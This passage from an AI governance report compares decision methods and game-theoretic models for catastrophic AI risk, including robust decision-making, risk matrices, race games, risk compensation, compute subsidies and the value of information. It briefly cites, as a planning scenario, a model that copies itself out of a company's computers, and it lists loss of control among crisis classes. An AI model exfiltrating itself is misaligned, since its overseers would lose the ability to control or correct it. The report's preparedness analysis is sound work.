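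The boxes also help identify what to monitor. Nobody can observe A − B directly, but if rivals were taking longer and longer to match the leading AI model, coming first would probably be worth more. The agreement could use this delay as a signpost and require more sharing when it passed a certain length.

### Proposals and a pilot for AI

No one seems to have fully applied RDM to catastrophic AI risk yet, with a simulation model and thousands of futures. Existing work consists of proposals, lists of actions that might be useful in any future, and one small pilot based on ratings.

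Lempert's 2025 paper makes a general case for such methods in a period when both experts and officials are sure to be surprised. It recommends using several models instead of one and developing policies with the people they affect.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies the idea to leading AI companies' policies on what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. These policies concentrate on prevention and include little about how companies, cloud providers and governments would work together if prevention failed. For example, they have no explicit plan for a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but then fails to improve itself. Mengesha recommends using RDM to find such weaknesses and proposes a public registry of scenarios. Companies and agencies would file plans in advance, stating what would make them act and what they would do,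 and might forfeit a bond if they failed to act. The filings could be confidential, which seems wise because an attacker could search them for gaps.

In the pilot, reported in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) asked which government capabilities would be useful in the widest range of AI crises. Their scenarios cover loss of control, concentration of power, and biological and cyber threats involving AI. Within each of these classes, they varied three features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, to make the scenarios as different as possible. They then rated how useful each capability would be in each scenario and whether it could itself cause harm.

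Mengesha and colleagues call a capability "no-regret" in a scenario if it is at least moderately effective and has no severe side effects. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest by this rule, and also led under most of the other rules the researchers tried. They suggest that a government might therefore be able to act before deciding how much risk it will accept.

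That agreement is less impressive than it looks, because four of the five rules use the same minimum for effectiveness. The fifth counts only capabilities that would stop the crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified most often, at 32 percent. A government that wants to be able to end a crisis, not just manage it, would therefore have different priorities.

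Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their work is preliminary. They did the ratings themselves and covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, rating each at most twice. Rating every capability once in all 28 scenarios would take 1,820 judgments. The method also doesn't use simulation, so it can't reveal failures that the raters didn't think of.

### Actions without regrets

The search for actions that make sense in any future was also a theme of a meeting at the US Capitol in September 2025, which brought together about 80 people from government, industry, universities and civil society. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports broad support for "no-regrets" actions, which improve preparedness without requiring a confident forecast. The federation drew six options from the discussion and its own later analysis:

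- define dangerous capabilities and the signposts that would show they were close;
- build the government's own capacity to test AI systems;
- plan and rehearse for AI emergencies;
- set up trusted channels for information from AI companies;
- create a central office to coordinate the government's work on AI risk;
- coordinate more closely with allies.

These are sensible suggestions, but nobody tested them across a set of futures, and "no regrets" is too strong a label. Strictly, a policy has no regret only if it is the best available in every future. A new coordination office costs money and competes with the testing programme for the few officials who understand AI, so one of the two may well prove to be the wrong priority. Information channels could even do harm if close rivals learned from a leak how close they were, because they might then cut corners, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues'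 model.

In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) think technical expertise, testing capacity and forums for international coordination are worth having whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, but that strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if it arrives soon. They also warn that people can justify almost any precaution by appealing to catastrophe, while the losses from excessive caution, such as research that nobody pursues, are hard to see.

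Sarma and colleagues suggest signposts for reconsidering policies that depend on timing, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. But they advise against having these signposts trigger automatic responses. AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy dramatically. People disagree about what crossing a threshold means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

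This advice is realistic, but the water agency's updates prevented failures in the simulation because a measured gap always led to action. A signpost that only starts a discussion will prevent fewer failures, especially if AI advances faster than the discussion. A compromise would be to commit in advance to modest, easily reversed steps, such as extra testing, and leave larger ones to judgment.

### What more simulations cannot fix

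Engineers can check a water model against decades of records, but no such records exist for a race to AGI. Sarma and colleagues note that even the influential models of when AGI will arrive usually come from a single team or person, and that other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce their results. An imperfect model is less of a problem for RDM than for forecasting, because RDM explores what follows from different assumptions. But if the model leaves out the way a disaster would happen, even 10,000 runs will not reveal it.

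A large sample can also seem complete when it isn't. The computer varies only the factors that someone has listed, so no future in the race example includes a third country or an accident that looks like an attack. Mengesha and colleagues report that 12 of 15 national scenarios used in American emergency planning involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards it. They chose their own scenarios more systematically, but admit that another team would have chosen differently.

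Leaving out probabilities does not remove this problem. When analysts count the futures in which a policy succeeds, they rank policies exactly as they would if every simulated future were equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, look to both decision theory and voting theory for reasons to prefer policies that do well enough in many futures. In the voting analogy, each future has one vote, so analysts who include more futures of one kind give that kind more votes. Analysts can check the result by repeating the count with different ranges and seeing whether the same policy still ranks first.

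The remaining difficulty is that opponents react to policy. If analysts drew a rival's choice at random, as they do rainfall, and fixed the chance of restraint at 50 percent, an agreement to share technology would look less useful than it is because its effect on that chance would be left out. Signposts have a similar weakness, since a rival that knows what will trigger a response can stay just below the threshold or hide its actions.

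Analysts can deal with this by placing a game inside each simulated future and working out the rival's best reply to each policy. The race example already does this, which is why sharing the technology raised the proportion of futures in which restraint can hold. But racing is also an equilibrium in all of those futures. Restraint is the better choice only if a country's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. If the computer also draws that estimate from between 0 and 1, restraint is the better choice in 29 percent of futures without sharing and 44 percent with it.

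The game doesn't solve the other problems. Its payoffs still come from ranges that someone chose, it has only two countries, and its players respond to incentives more precisely than the volunteers in the laboratory race did. Analysts could run several games in the same futures, including ones in which rivals copy each other or misread an accident. A policy that worked in only one of these games would depend on a particular theory of how rivals behave.

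## Ranking risks and policies with the models

A government that has tested its policies against many futures still has to decide what to pay for first. Many organisations set priorities with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other, and a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. National and international standards have encouraged the use of these grids, and analysts apply them to problems as different as terrorism and road building.

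### What a risk matrix hides

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found little rigorous research on whether risk matrices improve decisions. Cox showed that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 percent. It can give very different risks the same rating, or rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

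Suppose a matrix scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and divides each scale at 0.5. A hazard is rated low if both scores are below 0.5, medium if one is above, and high if both are. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is rated low, and its risk (likelihood times severity) is 0.14. One with a likelihood of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 is rated medium, but its risk is only 0.065. If the two scores of every hazard add up to 0.75, so that the most severe hazards are the least likely, every medium hazard has a lower risk than every low one, and an official would do better to pick hazards at random than to follow the ratings.

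Cox calls risk matrices "worse than useless" when frequent hazards are mild and severe ones are rare. AI risks may well follow this pattern, since AI-assisted fraud is common and does limited damage, while a loss of control would be rare and do enormous damage.

Finer scales help, but two risks in the same cell can still differ almost a hundredfold with the factor-of-ten bands that Wisakanto and colleagues often use. Cox also objects that the ratings are no basis for dividing a budget among countermeasures. Finer scales can't fix this, because the ratings contain no information about how much a measure would reduce a risk or what it would cost.

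### Counting the reduction after rivals respond

A better measure of a policy's priority is

(expected loss without the policy − expected loss with it, once rivals have responded) / cost

Finding the loss after rivals respond requires a game. In RAND's race game with A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the gain from speed is 16, and restraint can hold only if c, the shared harm from racing, is larger. Suppose a safety research programme would cut c from 20 to 12. A ranking by size of risk would credit the programme with removing 40 percent of the danger. The game gives a different answer:

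| | c = 20 | c = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 60 each, an equilibrium | 60 each, not an equilibrium |
| Both race | 40 each, an equilibrium | 48 each, the only equilibrium |

If the countries were holding back, the research makes racing safe enough that they start, and each country's payoff falls from 60 to 48. If they were already racing, each gains 8. Whether the research helps therefore depends on which equilibrium they were in. A government that assigns probability q to restraint expects its payoff to change by 8(1 − q) − 12q, which is positive only if q is below 40 percent.

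The size of the improvement matters too. Cutting c from 20 to 17 leaves restraint possible, but each country must be 94 percent confident that the other will hold back, up from 80 percent. The damage is greatest when c is just below 16. Countries that abandon restraint lose 15 each if c falls to 15, but only 2 each if it falls to 2.

Racing is the more realistic starting point today, because the White House Accord sets no limit on speed and OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 were short. Safety research therefore looks worth funding now, and the reversal matters mainly if countries later agree to hold back.

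The reversal also depends on the assumption that safety research does not benefit countries that hold back. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain.

### How much of a safety improvement survives competition

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model from a 2022 working paper by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and three colleagues. In the model, companies choose a point on a curve that trades safety against performance. A breakthrough makes AI safer at any given level of performance, but companies may respond by building more powerful and riskier systems.

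Safety improvements can encourage people to take more risks, an effect economists call risk compensation. Seat belts and bicycle helmets encourage some risk-taking, though usually not enough to cancel their benefits. Competition can make the effect much stronger. Suppose a safety breakthrough cuts the chance of disaster at the present level of performance from 20 to 10 percent. If each company then raises performance to beat its rivals, the chance may climb back to 20 percent.

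Companies cannot respond in this way if they have already pushed performance as far as is practical, so any safety improvement then lowers the risk. Safety research may therefore help most when companies care least about safety, and a small improvement may achieve nothing when they are already fairly careful. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, similarly argues that safety work is simply good if developers are not holding back for the sake of safety, because they have no restraint to give up.

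A safety improvement can raise the total risk in Trager and colleagues' model, but Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice. It happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and the model uses a particular formula to determine who wins. Safety improvements raise risk more easily in the RAND game because countries there can only switch between full restraint and full racing. This all-or-nothing choice poorly describes companies adjusting their safety budgets, but it better fits a treaty that either holds or collapses.

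Gan's model of three racing labs gives a result between these extremes. If safety research became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept spending 50 percent of their computing power on capability research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs respond by raising that share to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tried, this response cancelled between 26 and 34 percent of the benefit. The figures are illustrative, but they suggest discounting the value of safety research rather than dismissing it.

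### Cheaper computing power

Governments can also influence safety through the price of computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which improves the odds of avoiding a disaster:

performance = constant × (computing power for performance)^β

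safety = constant × (computing power for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

Here α measures how fast computing power improves safety, β measures how fast it improves performance, and θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. If a developer doubles spending on both safety and performance, safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α = β = 0.5, this factor is 1.19 at θ = 0.5 and 0.84 at θ = 1.5.

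Among identical developers, more expensive computing power therefore makes a disaster less likely if θ is above α/β and more likely if it is below. A tax on AI chips could lower or raise the risk, depending on a number that nobody knows well. Jensen and colleagues say there is far less research on how safety improves with computing power than on how performance improves with it.

They also consider subsidising one developer's computing power. A large enough subsidy can bring the chance of disaster close to zero, because rivals can hardly compete and the favoured developer can afford to be careful. This assumes that the developer wants performance only in order to win. Smaller subsidies can backfire. When one developer is better at turning computing power into performance, the best policy depends on θ:

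- At moderately high values, subsidising the stronger developer is best, because a longer lead lets it spend more on safety.
- At very high values, giving no subsidy can be best.
- At low values, if any developer can cause a disaster, helping the weaker one is better than helping the stronger one, which would push the weaker one to cut corners.

Subsidizing the most careful developer does not reliably improve safety either. If only the winner can cause a disaster, it is the right choice when the other developer thinks safety is trivially easy. When the two differ only somewhat on this, the subsidy often lowers safety. If they differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidizing the less worried one is often better, because the more worried one will sacrifice less safety to keep up.

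Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model on a computer for many settings, so the patterns have not been proved to hold in general. The subsidies pay for computing power that the recipient can use as it likes. A government could instead require a certain level of safety in return for the discount, an option Jensen and colleagues leave to later research. They also cite a 2021 study by Han and others in which penalties for unsafe development and rewards for safe development both reduced risk under some conditions, but only penalties could lead to overregulation.

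### Ranking packages of policies

If c is 10 in the RAND game, racing is the dominant strategy and each country gets 50. Restraint becomes possible once the gain from speed falls below 10. Starting from the original payoffs, governments could achieve this in either of two ways:

- share benefits until B exceeds 50, because 0.2 × (100 − 50) = 10;
- reduce the speed advantage until x exceeds 0.375, because 0.125 × 80 = 10.

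If the winner pays for the sharing out of its own gains, a transfer of just over 15 is enough, because it lowers A while raising B. To raise x, governments would have to make it easier for a restrained country to catch up with one that starts racing. Raising both B and x requires a smaller change in each. For example, with B at 35 and x at 0.35, the gain from speed is 9.75.

Restraint also requires trust, so a measure that is useless alone may be valuable in combination. Suppose a government can buy any of three measures, each at a cost of 2. Research cuts c from 10 to 6. Sharing commits the winner to transfer 20 to the other country, which lowers the gain from speed to 8. Verification raises each country's confidence in the other's restraint from 50 to 90 percent. These are the results for one country, compared with the 50 it gets now:

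| Package | Cost | What the countries do | Payoff | Improvement per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 2 | Race | 54 | 2 |
| Sharing | 2 | Race | 50 | 0 |
| Verification | 2 | Race | 50 | 0 |
| Research and sharing | 4 | Race | 54 | 1 |
| Research and verification | 4 | Race | 54 | 1 |
| Sharing and verification | 4 | Restrain | 60 | 2.5 |
| All three | 6 | Race | 54 | 0.7 |

A government with a budget of 4 should buy sharing and verification together, even though each is worthless alone and research ranks first among single policies. Sharing makes restraint possible, and verification provides the 80 percent confidence that restraint then requires. Adding research to this package would lower the payoff from 60 to 54, because c would fall below the gain from speed.

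A larger transfer would solve that problem. If the winner handed over 27, restraint could hold even with c at 6, and the research would reduce each country's loss from 10 to 6 if the agreement collapsed. Five possible measures make only 31 packages, so a government can compare them all.

### What information is worth

Some money might be better spent on finding out which policy is right. The value of perfect information is

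Σₛ p(s) × max_d u(d, s) − max_d Σₛ p(s) u(d, s)

The first part is the expected payoff of a government that learns which future s it faces and then picks the best policy d. The second part is the highest expected payoff it can get if it must pick d without knowing s.

In the earlier choice between racing, pacing alone and pacing if verified, the three futures had probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A government that knew which future was coming would get 80, 60 or 15, which averages 0.6 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.2 × 15 = 63. Without that knowledge, its best policy is Race, which averages 54, so perfect information is worth 63 − 54 = 9.

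Learning only whether the hazard is high is also worth 9, because pacing alone is best in both of the high-hazard futures. Learning only whether the rival would reciprocate is worth 2.5, assuming the chance that it would is one half whatever the hazard. Once the government knows the hazard, learning about the rival is worth nothing. In this example, the government would do better to spend money on testing how dangerous AI is than on spying on the rival's intentions.

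Real tests are sometimes wrong. A test that correctly identifies the hazard 80 percent of the time is worth 4.1, and one that is right 60 percent of the time is worth only 0.8.

The calculation still uses probabilities, but the government doesn't have to agree on exact ones. If the probability of low hazard could be anything from 0.2 to 0.6, with the remainder split equally, perfect information is worth between 6.2 and 10.1. A reliable answer that costs less than 6.2 is therefore worth buying at any probability in that range.

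The method can overstate the value of information in a race, because rivals may learn the same thing and react. A single decision-maker can always ignore a finding, so information never has negative value for them. But two evenly matched rivals who both learn how close they are may cut corners on safety and end up worse off, as in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model.

Setting the payoffs in such calculations often requires putting a price on human lives. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) avoids this for global catastrophic risks by measuring how far information improves the cost-effectiveness of reducing the risk. It illustrates the method with asteroids and other objects that might hit the Earth.

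In an invented example, AI safeguards X and Y each cost $100 million, and the government can afford only one. X lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 2 in 10,000. Y lowers it by 5 in 10,000 if it works, but it has only a 30 percent chance of working, so its expected reduction is 1.5 in 10,000. Without more information, X is the better purchase. If a study could reveal whether Y works, the government could choose Y if it does and X if it doesn't, which would raise the expected reduction to 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.9 in 10,000. At X's price, the extra 0.9 in 10,000 would cost $45 million, so the study is worth up to that much. Barrett adds that imperfect information can also be very valuable.

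### How much to spend in total

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates how large the whole budget should be. The main assumptions are:

- AI has a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction, and the danger arrives once, after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of this risk.
- Spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part.
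- A life is worth $10 million, about 180 times a year's consumption per person in the United States.
- The welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

If a country spends a share s of its GDP each year for ten years, the remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(10s)

The best share is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones uses a GDP of $85,000 per person, so this comes to more than $13,000 per person each year. For comparison, the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3 percent.

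The number is this large because life is valued so highly. A person's remaining life is worth about 120 years of consumption after allowing for the ten-year wait, so removing a 0.5 percent risk of losing it is worth 0.6 of a year's consumption.

The best share of GDP to spend depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to 8.3 percent if the extinction risk is 0.5 percent, and to 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5 percent if one future generation's welfare also counts. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with parameters drawn from wide ranges, including extinction risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best share averaged 8.1 percent across the runs. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of them and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

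The weakest assumption is how effectively spending reduces risk, for which there is little evidence. Nobody knows whether spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, or whether there are enough good projects to absorb even 1 percent of GDP. The estimate supports spending a lot if effective measures can be found, but it can't show which measures are effective.

Jones's model also leaves out competition between rivals. If a faster race cancelled 30 percent of the benefit of spending, roughly as in Gan's model, the removable part of the risk would fall from 50 to 35 percent, and the best share to spend under Jones's formula would be about 12 percent. If the spending destroyed an agreement to hold back, as in the RAND example, the best amount to spend on that measure could be zero.

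### Comparing the main levers

A government can use this table as a list of conditions to check before it spends heavily on any one policy.

| Lever | Models that favour it | Condition | Models that warn against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Abraham and colleagues; Fudenberg and Koh; Gan's model of a pause | Each side prefers restraint if the other holds back, or can punish cheating in time | Emery-Xu and colleagues: without an agreement, close rivals who learn each other's capabilities may cut corners |
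| Benefit sharing | Abraham and colleagues; Stafford and Trager; Tan | The winner keeps its promise; in Stafford and Trager's high-stakes cases, the gap is neither too small nor too large | Stafford and colleagues: shared knowledge may make a hopeless laggard capable enough to gamble |
| Safety research | Fudenberg and Koh; Gan; Trager and colleagues | Developers are already racing flat out, or the improvement is large | Abraham and colleagues: restraint can collapse if racing becomes safer; Stafford and colleagues: a modest improvement may prompt early deployment |
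| Slower development | Gan; Fudenberg and Koh; Roussel and colleagues | The limit binds all the leading developers, and safety improves in the meantime | Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues: limiting resources can backfire when there are few firms; Jensen and colleagues: so can dearer computing power if θ is low |
| Sabotage threats | Hendrycks and colleagues' MAIM proposal | Detection and sabotage are likely to succeed, and the threatening state is willing to act | Root: the option of a preemptive strike makes competition worse; Wildeford and Delaney: the target may deter the saboteur |
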